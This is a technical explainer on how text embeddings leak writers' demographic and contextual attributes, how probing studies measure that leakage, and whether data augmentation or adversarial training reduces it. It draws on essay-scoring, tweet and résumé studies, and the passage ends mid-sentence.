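# Demographic and Contextual Leakage in Text Embeddings, and Whether Data Augmentation Reduces It

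## What text embeddings are and what counts as leakage

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of text. The program that produces it is called an encoder. Encoders place texts with similar content close together, so a computer can compare, search or sort texts by doing arithmetic. Embeddings can also be the input to another model, called a downstream model, which does a task such as scoring essays, screening job applicants or sorting social media posts. For example, *Disentangling Learning from Judgment* (Borchers, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 30,585 written answers to school mathematics questions into embeddings of 384 numbers each and trained a simple linear model to predict the teacher's grade from them. Embeddings like these, which represent a person's answer to a question, are called response embeddings.

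No one assigns a meaning to each number in an embedding. Embeddings often contain information that nobody meant to use, and this information is called leakage. It may be demographic, such as the writer's gender, race, age or first language, or contextual, such as the source of the text, the question it answers or the person who graded it. (In machine learning, "leakage" also has an unrelated meaning, which is test data getting into the training data.) One proposed remedy is data augmentation, which means adding selected, edited or machine-written texts to the training data so that a model is less likely to rely on such signals.

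### How an encoder turns a text into numbers

An encoder first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers, or vector, for each one. A neural network then adjusts every token's vector according to the tokens around it, so that "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". This leaves one vector per token, and a final step called pooling reduces them to a single vector. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, describe two common ways to do it: keep only the last token's vector, or average them all,

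$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} h_i ,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th of the text's $\ell$ tokens.

Training determines what information these numbers encode, and it usually has two stages. In the first, developers hide words in text and adjust the network to predict them better. Clues about the writer improve these predictions. In "that film was ___ good", a teenager on a forum might have written "lowkey" and a retired lawyer "rather", and the earlier sentences hint at which kind of person is writing. A network that encodes age, dialect and register therefore predicts better than one that encodes only the subject matter.

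The second stage is contrastive learning, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, describe as the standard method. The network receives a text $x$, a partner $y^+$ that belongs with it, and $N$ unrelated texts $y_i^-$, and training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,y^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,y_i^-)/\tau}} .$$

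Here $s$ is a similarity score, normally the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as $x$ moves towards its partner and away from the rest. The formula has no term for meaning, so what counts as similar depends entirely on the pairs. Developers often use pairs from the web, such as a title and its article, a post and its comment, or a sentence and the one after it. Two neighbouring sentences share a topic, but they also share an author, a dialect and a website, and any of these helps the model pick the true partner.

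Song and Raghunathan used embeddings from an encoder trained on such pairs to classify hundreds of authors. With only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, they did 1.5 to 3 times as well as with older methods of style analysis or embeddings trained in other ways. They also recovered 50% to 70% of the original words from popular sentence embeddings.

Training on pairs that match in meaning, such as questions and relevant passages, weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of 40 models on 96 datasets of writing style, tested how well simple linguistic features could be recovered from each model's embeddings. Each feature was split into five equal groups, so guessing would score 20%. RoBERTa-large, trained only to predict hidden words, scored 57.9%, and E5-large-v2, which was also trained to match texts by content, scored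 49.0%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) found no gap. Average word length could be predicted equally well from an off-the-shelf E5 encoder and from three encoders trained to recognise authors (an R² of about 0.58 in each, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The R² figures come from the layer of each network where the feature was easiest to predict, while the STEB figures come from the final output, which probably explains the difference.

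A text embedding represents a passage's facts, wording and style together in one list of numbers, and wording can affect that list more than facts do. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) paired each of 8,327 test passages with a near-copy that changed one fact (a magnesium surface became a beryllium one) and a thorough rewording that kept the facts intact. A small general-purpose encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewording in 99.58% of cases.

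### Reading an attribute that nobody supplied

The example below shows how a classifier detects such a signal, using an invented encoder that represents each essay with only two numbers. Two of the four essays come from speakers of language A and two from speakers of language B.

| Essay | First language | Embedding | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
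| 3 | B | (2, 3) | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | B | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

Suppose that the sum of the two numbers tracks the quality of the essay, and that the difference tracks a habit of phrasing, such as how often the writer uses "the". Nobody entered the writers' first languages, but anyone who knows the first language of a few writers can fit a logistic classifier to predict first language from the two numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With weights of 2 and −2, essays 1 and 2 get $z = 2$, a probability of 0.88 that the writer's first language is A, and essays 3 and 4 get $z = -2$, a probability of 0.12.

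Deleting a column would not hide the attribute, because the first number alone ranks an A essay above a B essay in three of the four pairings. This proportion, 0.75, is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With both numbers, the AUC is 1. Real encoders can spread an attribute over hundreds of numbers in the same way.

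A probe is a classifier trained to find out what embeddings reveal. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) count an attribute as leaked if a probe trained on the embeddings can predict it better than chance. They trained an encoder to classify the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced by race, with dialect as a proxy for race. A probe trained on the encoder's output still identified the writer's race 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe results depend a good deal on the probe's design.

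### Readable, used, unfair

Three questions about leakage need separate evidence: whether someone can read an attribute from the embedding, whether the downstream model uses it, and whether the outcome is unfair. Writers on leakage often conflate them.

In the example, a scoring model that adds the two numbers gives the essays 5, 1, 5 and 1. First language can be read perfectly from the embeddings, but the model doesn't use it. Suppose the human raters who supplied the training scores gave every A essay 0.2 points too much and every B essay 0.2 too little, which is a form of label bias. A linear model fitted to those scores has weights of 1.2 and 0.8, and it gives the essays 5.2, 1.2, 4.8 and 0.8. The embeddings and the probe's AUC have not changed, but the model now scores A speakers 0.4 points higher than B speakers for equally good essays because of their first language.

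Real networks, too, may not use a property that can be read from their representations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists as a main limitation that a probe shows a correlation between a representation and a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that sums three numbers, in which one internal value perfectly encodes the sum of the first two but the output depends on a different value. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the representation, checked whether the predictions changed, and found that a high probe score did not mean the model needed the property. Kulumba and colleagues found that encoders that revealed style equally well differed fourfold in how well they retrieved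 texts by the same author (recall in the top 20 results of 0.12 against 0.49), and traced the difference to how each system compared the texts.

Making an attribute unreadable from an embedding can remove the need to ask whether a model uses it. Elazar and Goldberg prove that this works when groups and task labels are perfectly balanced. In that setting, if no classifier can read the attribute, decisions based on the embedding satisfy demographic parity (equal rates of positive decisions for each group) and have equal error rates across groups. Real data are rarely balanced like that. According to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it across all possible populations. Ensuring fairness therefore requires data on the people the model will be used on.

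### When a signal belongs in the score

Some signals that correlate with a group are exactly what a test should measure. In educational testing, the knowledge and skills that a test is meant to assess are called the construct. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, call a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. Any other influence on scores, such as the resolution of the candidate's screen, is construct-irrelevant.

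Whether traces of a writer's first language in an embedding count as leakage depends on what the test is meant to measure. A first language affects spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure. These are part of what an English writing test should assess, but they are irrelevant when the same pupil answers a question meant to assess collaboration. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) draws this distinction for automated scoring.

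Even within an English test, leakage is hard to separate from information the task needs. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) uses 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test, by speakers of 11 languages. Human raters put 61.2% of the German speakers' essays in the top score band, compared with 17.1% of the Japanese speakers' essays. Gayed's counts imply that the score band alone separates German from Japanese writers with an AUC of about 0.76. An embedding that recorded only proficiency would therefore still leak first language. Some researchers account for this by measuring conditional leakage, which is what an embedding reveals about an attribute beyond what the task label already reveals.

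Gayed then tested whether an automated scorer showed differences between language groups beyond those in the human bands. Among essays that the raters had put in the same band, the model scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian languages, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the middle and 0.30 in the high one. The bands are coarse, so the European-language essays may have been better within each band, or the model may have reacted to habits of phrasing that the scoring guide does not count. Gayed could not tell which, because the public corpus gives only the bands, and a probe could not have settled it either. The scorer was a language model trained to output a score directly, with no separate embedding step, but the same difficulty applies to embeddings.

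### The numbers that studies report

AUC is used to evaluate both probes and downstream models. For a probe, the hoped-for AUC is 0.5, which *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), an audit of machine-written German résumés, interprets as no detectable leakage. For a downstream model, a higher AUC is better. Borchers and colleagues predicted grades with an AUC of 0.626 from the pupils' answers alone and 0.815 after adding each teacher's grading history.

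ABROCA is the area between two groups' ROC curves, the curves from which AUC is calculated. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a model correctly flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. An ABROCA of 0 means that the model separates the classes equally well in both groups. ABROCA does not detect a constant bonus given to one group, because adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the ranking within that group, and so its curve, unchanged.

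Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of scores agree beyond what chance would produce. In the notation of *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025),

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}E_{ij}} ,$$

where $O_{ij}$ counts the essays that got score $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, $E_{ij}$ is the count to expect if the two had scored independently, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. Plain kappa charges the same penalty for every disagreement. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual form in essay scoring, makes the penalty proportional to $(i-j)^2$, so that a two-point miss costs four times as much as a one-point miss. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect agreement; by the convention that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows, 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything above that "almost perfect". Both that work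 and *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warn that the figure depends on how the scores are spread. Gayed's results illustrate this: the model matched the human band for 76.5% of German speakers and 76.1% of Arabic speakers, but kappa was 0.53 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, whose essays spanned the bands more widely.

The standardized mean difference is the average gap between human and machine scores within one group, measured on a common scale. Testing specialists look closely at any group where it exceeds 0.1 in either direction. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) lists it, along with kappa by subgroup, among the usual fairness checks and notes that these checks may miss small groups altogether.

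It can also raise a false alarm. Loukina and colleagues simulated a scorer of spoken English that added random noise to the human score and took no account of first language. The measured difference was still −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers. Noise pulls predictions towards the average, which lowers the scores of a group with many high scorers and raises those of a group with many low scorers. When every group had the same distribution of human scores, the differences shrank below 0.02. With a real scoring engine, German speakers' machine scores, relative to their human scores, were lower than Spanish speakers' overall but higher at equal proficiency. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how the test is used.

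The agreement and fairness measures use the human scores as the ground truth, so they cannot detect bias in those scores. The biased model in the two-number example reproduces its raters' scores exactly, so its kappa would be 1 and its ABROCA and standardized mean difference would be 0.

### Where augmentation can act

Added texts can enter at three points, and they do different things at each.

Augmentation can first enter during the encoder's own training. Contrastive learning relies on a form of it when texts are unpaired, because developers create pairs by cropping two pieces from one document or by passing the same text through the network twice with random parts of the network switched off. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) compares these two methods. The network learns to keep what the paired texts share and discard what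 differs. Two crops of one essay share a writer, so cues to the writer survive. Pairs that say the same thing in different people's styles would push the network to discard those cues.

Another option is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on an encoder that already works. Adeola fine-tuned the small encoder on 66,610 passages, training it to place each passage close to a machine-written rewording and far from a near-copy with a wrong fact. On a separate dataset, the average similarity between versions of a text in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But accuracy fell from 71% to 53% for a classifier that used the embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The encoder also still placed the factually wrong near-copy closer to the original than the rewording in about seven cases out of ten. Fine-tuning can also target a gap between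 groups directly. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026), contrastive fine-tuning cut the difference in scoring error between native speakers and second-language writers of strong essays from 0.103 to 0.062, while agreement with human raters rose slightly.

The easiest place to add texts is the downstream model's training set, and many developers have no other choice because they get their embeddings from an encoder they cannot alter. An encoder that stays fixed while someone trains a model on top of it is called frozen. Its output for a given text depends only on the text and the encoder's own weights, so adding essays to the downstream training set can change whether the downstream model uses a signal but cannot remove the signal from the embeddings. In the two-number example, enough additional essays with unbiased scores would move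 the scoring model's weights from 1.2 and 0.8 back towards 1 and 1, and the unearned bonus for A speakers would shrink. Essay 1 would still have the embedding (3, 2), and the probe would still identify the first language of all four writers.

A study may still report lower leakage after this kind of augmentation if the researchers train or test their probe on the enlarged collection. The added texts may contain fewer cues to the writer, which lowers the probe's average score without changing the embeddings of the original texts. A fair comparison uses the same texts for the probe before and after augmentation.

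## Reading demographic attributes from embeddings with a trained classifier

Most of the evidence that embeddings leak comes from probes, the classifiers that researchers train to predict an attribute from embeddings. A probe's score depends on the encoder, but also on which texts the researchers chose, how they divided them and what they compared the result with. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports that a single probe on one language model reaches an AUC of 1.0 on matched sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a collection where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions.

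### How a probing study works

To test whether an encoder's embeddings of school essays reveal the writer's gender, a researcher first needs essays by writers whose gender is known. The writers may supply the labels themselves, as in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), where a probe on OpenAI text-embedding-3-large embeddings of admissions files predicted applicants' self-reported gender with an AUC of 0.996. Other researchers have to infer the labels. Elazar and Goldberg used tweets by 436 people whose gender annotators had judged from names and photographs. For race, they used labels that a program inferred from a tweet's words and the sender's location. Labels based partly on a tweet's words are bound to be easy to predict from those words, so Elazar and Goldberg call their race data an extreme case.

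The researcher then runs every essay through the encoder and stores the embeddings. She keeps the encoder frozen while she trains the probe. Otherwise, training could make the encoder record gender because that would improve the probe's predictions, and the score would no longer describe the original embeddings.

Next she divides the essays into a training set and a test set, keeping all of each pupil's essays in the same set. Otherwise the probe can learn to recognise individual pupils and recall their gender, which makes its score higher than it would be on new pupils. Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age results may have this problem. Their 170,000 tweets came from 436 users, about 390 each, and their description of the split does not mention keeping each user's tweets together. If they divided the tweets at random, nearly every user had tweets in both sets.

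The attribute should also be balanced across the labels of the main task. Suppose girls wrote 80% of the high-scoring essays and boys wrote 80% of the low-scoring ones. A probe could then guess gender correctly up to 80% of the time from an embedding that recorded only essay quality. If the researcher samples equal numbers of girls and boys within each score band, quality no longer helps the probe, and any gender information it still finds is conditional leakage.

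She also has to choose the kind of probe. A linear probe, such as the logistic classifier in the two-number example, finds signals that a linear downstream model could also use. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, can also find signals that depend on combinations of numbers. But a powerful enough probe can learn to compute the answer from information that the encoder never organised. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, notes that probes can reach high accuracy even on encoders with random weights.

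The last step is to decide what counts as a high score. Chance is the obvious comparison, but with few texts the score moves around by luck. For a probe with no real signal, the standard deviation of the AUC is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of test texts from the two groups. With 50 texts in each group it is 0.058, so an AUC of 0.55 could easily be luck. Since the figure shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the researcher needs about four times as many texts to halve it.

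The other comparison is with a classifier trained on the text itself. Garg proposes two reference points for a probe score, a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that some simple part of the input achieves on its own, such as the length or topic of an essay. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the whole input, since no embedding holds more information about a writer than the text it came from. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe recovers,

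$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}} .$$

Garg tested this on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the network still recorded about the same share of the information available in the data. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it.

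### Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg followed most of this procedure in 2018, and many later studies copied their design. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a tweet word by word, on two tasks with no obvious connection to who wrote the tweet. One was to predict whether the tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions beforehand. They then froze each network and trained a probe, which they call an attacker, to predict race, gender or age from its output. All test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

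| Task the encoder learned | Attribute | Classifier trained on the tweets for the attribute | Probe, encoder trained on balanced data | Probe, encoder trained on unbalanced data | Probe, encoder trained with an adversary (balanced data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
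| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

In the unbalanced data, 80% of the tweets with one task label came from one demographic group, and 80% of those with the other label came from the other group, so the attribute helped predict the task label. Encoders trained on these data leaked more, by 0.3 to 9 points.

These figures matter for data augmentation because one reason to add texts is to even out such imbalances. Balancing the data reduced leakage, most of all for race in the sentiment task. But the probes still scored 9 to 22 points above chance on encoders trained on perfectly balanced data, where race, gender and age gave no information about the task label. Dialect and vocabulary probably explain the remaining leakage, since an encoder needs to represent slang to judge the mood of a tweet, and people of different ages and backgrounds use different slang.

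Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, which other researchers had released as a general-purpose encoder for mood and sentiment. It had learned from 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis best fitted a sentence. Probes on its embeddings reached 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age, compared with 83.9%, 67.7% and 64.8% for classifiers that Elazar and Goldberg trained directly on the tweets themselves. Using DeepMoji embeddings in place of the tweets would therefore have hidden almost nothing about these attributes.

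#### Why a fresh probe is necessary

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to remove the signal during training. Elazar and Goldberg attached a second classifier, called an adversary, to the encoder's output. Each training step adjusted the adversary to predict race better, then adjusted the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. The encoder was also learning the sentiment task, so in principle it would end up recording sentiment but not race.

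The method appeared to work during training, as the adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder, discarded the adversary and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets that were not used to train the encoder, a new classifier reached 59.7%.

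One plausible explanation is that the embeddings kept changing while the adversary trained. The encoder only had to defeat the current adversary at each step, which it could do by moving the signal elsewhere in the embedding. A new classifier trains on fixed embeddings for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder had removed the attributes from its training tweets but failed to do so for new ones, because new classifiers could also predict the attributes from the training tweets. They also found that the tweets classifiers identified most consistently contained rarer words. The encoder may have seen these words too rarely to lose their association with one group.

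Stronger adversaries reduced leakage only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the leakage of race to 54.8% in the balanced sentiment task, but it also lowered sentiment accuracy from 67.4% to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the task at all. No setting removed the attribute completely, and the best setting often differed between attributes.

Leakage should be measured with a new probe, trained after the encoder has stopped changing. This applies to every remedy, including augmentation, because a low score from a classifier used to train the encoder shows only that this particular classifier cannot recover the attribute.

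### Identifying authors from a few sentences

Song and Raghunathan studied authorship, which is not a demographic attribute but depends on many of the same cues. They treated it as a privacy problem, asking how much an attacker could learn about the source of a text from only its embedding and a few labelled examples.

Song and Raghunathan took sentences from a collection of 14,000 books, using different books to train the encoders and to run the test. The attacker received between 10 and 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 authors and trained a linear classifier on their embeddings. The classifier then had to identify who wrote each of 250 new sentences per author. Song and Raghunathan counted an answer as correct if the true author was among the classifier's top five guesses. For comparison, they trained a neural network on the raw sentences.

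The network trained on raw text did worst in every setting, even though an embedding cannot contain more information than its text. Fifty sentences are too few for a new network to learn what distinguishes one writer's style from another's, whereas the encoder had already learned from 40 million sentences which features tend to go together. A text classifier therefore gives a fair estimate of the most an embedding could reveal only when it has plenty of training data or starts from a strong pretrained model.

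Encoders trained by contrastive learning on neighbouring sentences leaked the most. Leakage was lower from two other encoders, one trained to generate the surrounding sentences and one trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their advantage over the raw-text network shrank as the number of labelled sentences grew. It is unclear how much of the result reflects style, because sentences from the same novel share characters' names and settings, and the classifier may partly have recognised the book rather than its author.

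Song and Raghunathan also tried adversarial training, and reported that it cut this kind of attack by 80% while accuracy on four other language tasks stayed fairly stable. They measured this with classifiers trained on 10 or 50 sentences per author, to match the attacker they had in mind. An attacker with more data might recover more, since Elazar and Goldberg still found a signal when they trained their probes on more than 160,000 tweets.

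### Probes on current encoders

Recent work confirms that obvious cues are easy to read from modern embeddings, but what remains after deleting those cues varies greatly by language. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, asked 12 language models to write stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. They embedded the texts with multilingual E5-large, a widely used encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per text, and trained a logistic-regression probe to predict the protagonist's gender. They kept all the texts that one model had written about one occupation on the same side of each split, so the probe could not rely on memorising a model's stock story, such as one about a nurse. Then they deleted the protagonists' names and a list of gendered words and repeated the test on the same 200 texts of each type.

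| Texts | AUC, full text | AUC, names and gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English stories | 0.999 | 0.634 |
| English news | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| Chinese stories | 0.994 | 0.674 |
| Chinese news | 0.988 | 0.646 |
| French stories | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| French news | 0.997 | 0.960 |

French adjectives and participles change their endings to agree with the person they describe, so deleting "elle" and "Marie" leaves dozens of other clues in the text. English has few such endings, so the probe had to rely on subtler differences. In one pair of stories about children who wanted to be lawyers, the girl held her trial in a treehouse at home and the boy held his at a school careers day. The English and Chinese scores after deletion are still above chance, but 200 texts give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for English stories is 0.555 to 0.713.

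This experiment concerns a character's gender, which the text states outright, whereas a writer's gender would have to be inferred. Results for real people are weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal representations of Gemma and Llama models to predict people's demographic groups from their conversations with language models. The probes generally beat both random guessing and always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. As the title suggests, people of different groups tend to talk about different subjects, and a probe can use the subject to predict the group.

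High scores also need to be compared with how well the input text alone predicts the attribute. Garg made this comparison for four well-known probing studies, which had concluded that language models represent where places lie on a map, the position in a game of Othello, whether a statement is true, and which demographic group a user belongs to. Some of these conclusions held up, but the text largely explained others. If the text explains a demographic probe's score, the probe is weak evidence that the model forms a representation of its user. The score would still count as leakage, because anyone who held the model's representations could read the attribute from them.

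### What an anonymised résumé still reveals

An encoder can leak only what the text contains, so it helps to know how much demographic information remains after ordinary anonymisation. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* measured this for German résumés. The study took 30 real profiles from a job-matching company, with no names or other personal details, and paired each with 40 invented applicants, whose names suggested ten German men, ten German women, ten Turkish men and ten Turkish women. ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several sizes of the open model Qwen 3 each wrote a résumé for every pairing, which gave 1,200 résumés per model. Each profile's qualifications were the same for all 40 names, so any systematic difference between the résumés had to come from the name.

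They then removed names and contact details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". The probe was a logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that appear often in a résumé and lower for words that appear in many résumés. They split the data by profile, so that no profile appeared in both the training and test sets, and repeated the split 30 times.

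| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The probe used only about five words on average to predict gender from ChatGPT's résumés. The strongest was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which appeared more often in résumés with women's names. Résumés with men's names more often used "Fachmann", and after neutralisation the combined form "Fach-mann/-frau" still indicated a man, so the choice between two neutral expressions remained a clue to gender. Gemini tended to call men "Profi". The AUC for gender was 0.683 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.754 with the 8-billion one and 0.686 with the 14-billion one, so leakage did not increase steadily with model size.

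Ethnicity prediction was close to chance in almost every case, although the largest Qwen model reached 0.579. The clues the probe did find were plausible, such as "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), which mostly appeared in phrases like "Turkish (mother tongue)".

This study measured word counts and used no embeddings. It shows which signals the résumés contain, but an encoder might discard some of them, such as the difference between "Fachkraft" and "Fachmann", which mean nearly the same thing. An encoder might also pick up signals in word order or sentence structure that word counts miss, so embeddings of the same résumés could reveal ethnicity even though the word-count results were near chance. Language models wrote all the résumés, and the differences may be larger or smaller in résumés that people write themselves. Augmenting training data with machine-written texts carries a risk, because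 a language model given a person's name can put traces of it into text that never mentions gender.

### What a probe score cannot show

A probe can score highly by responding to something that tends to accompany an attribute, so a high score does not prove that the embedding records the attribute itself. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, tested this with grammatical gender in Spanish. They wrote a program that changes the gender of a noun and of every word that has to agree with it, and leaves the rest of the sentence the same. For example, "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". This breaks the link between gender and subject matter, sometimes with odd results, as when "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies".

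Probes on the original sentences predicted the noun's gender from embeddings of the whole sentence with more than 90% accuracy. When Amini and colleagues added the edited sentences to the test, accuracy fell to around 60%. The probes had evidently relied on context, such as childbirth, as well as gender. Probes trained on both kinds of sentence did better, but their accuracy was still well below the original level.

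The fall looks larger than it should for two reasons. In one of the two collections, 107 of the 128 relevant test sentences had a masculine noun, so a probe that always answered "masculine" would have scored 84% on them. After the edits, every sentence had a counterpart of the other gender, and the same probe would have scored 50%. The editing program also made mistakes, and a native speaker accepted only 76 in 100 of its gender changes. The experiment still shows that a probe trained on ordinary text can score well partly for the wrong reason. This matters less if the only concern is whether an attacker could guess a demographic attribute, since a guess based on topic is as damaging as one based on style. It matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because rewriting pronouns and endings will not remove a signal that comes from the topic.

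A low score can also be misleading, because the probe may be too simple to detect the attribute. Suppose an encoder gives essays by speakers of language A the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and essays by speakers of language B the embeddings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe scores each essay by a weighted sum of the two numbers, and every such probe has an AUC of 0.5 here. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every A speaker and −1 for every B speaker, so a nonlinear probe can separate the groups perfectly.

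Real embeddings can also encode an attribute in a way that a linear probe misses. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, a 2025 study of medical image encoders, found that a small neural network could predict the patient's race from some models' embeddings when a linear probe could not. The study also classified each patient by the most similar embeddings, which gave nearly random results for almost every model. Text embeddings show the same pattern after researchers have tried to remove an attribute from them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trained several nonlinear probes on embeddings that earlier methods had processed to remove race or gender. Even after the best of those methods, the probes' accuracy was 8 to 14 points above chance.

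A low score may also mean that few of the texts carry any signal. Take Hai and Li's collection in which only three sentences in ten mention a demographic attribute, and suppose that a probe reads every mention perfectly and gives all the other sentences a middling score. When it compares a random sentence from each group, both contain a mention 9% of the time and exactly one does 42% of the time, and the probe ranks all of these pairs correctly. In the remaining 49% neither sentence has a mention, and the probe is right half the time. The AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.755. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries a perfectly readable mention, Hai and Li's formula for the highest possible AUC reduces to

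$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha - \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} .$$

The AUC of 0.70 in their example is therefore close to the maximum, and it could come from an encoder that records every mention almost perfectly. Hai and Li tested the full formula on six open language models and four kinds of demographic attribute, and it predicted how the AUC changed as they varied the share of texts with a mention. A more powerful probe cannot exceed this limit, because the texts without a mention contain nothing for it to detect.

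Adding neutral texts to a collection lowers $\alpha$ and therefore the highest AUC a probe can reach, even though the encoder stays the same. The formula also gives the size of this drop.

Finally, a probe's score, high or low, does not show whether a downstream model uses the attribute. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on a language model's internal activations. Their accuracy was 0.988 for classifying whether a prompt used phrasing associated with men or women, but only 0.717 for classifying whether the name at the end of the prompt was a man's or a woman's. The paper interprets this as a sign that names contribute less to the model's later computation. That may well be true, but the gap in probe scores cannot establish it. To find out, researchers have to change the name, keep everything else the same and check whether the output changes.

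## Embeddings that reflect source, language, names, question or grader

Researchers can often detect contextual signals in embeddings, such as a text's source, without training a probe. They retrieve a text's nearest neighbours or cluster a collection, then check whether the grouped texts share a source or other contextual feature. For example, the nearest neighbours of a tweet about immigration are often other tweets, whereas they would include bills about immigration if embeddings recorded only subject matter.

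### How a source signal distorts search and clustering

Suppose an encoder gives four American political texts these embeddings, in which the first number tracks the source and the second tracks the topic.

| Text | Embedding | After subtracting the source's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet on immigration | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Tweet on health | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Bill on immigration | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
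| Bill on health | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The immigration tweet is 2 units from the health tweet and 4 units from the immigration bill, so a search for texts similar to the immigration tweet returns the health tweet, which is on the wrong topic. K-means, a common method that groups points around shared averages, would put the tweets in one cluster and the bills in the other.

Centring removes this distortion. The researcher averages the embeddings from each source, which gives (5, 0) for tweets and (1, 0) for bills, and subtracts that average from each of the source's embeddings. The two immigration texts then have the same embedding, and k-means groups the texts by topic.

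Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, describe the problem in general terms. They treat an embedding as a sum of parts, $x = B_z z + B_c c + \dots$, where $z$ is the content, $c$ is the source or language, and the matrices $B$ turn each into numbers. The usual similarity score for two texts multiplies their embeddings together, so it contains

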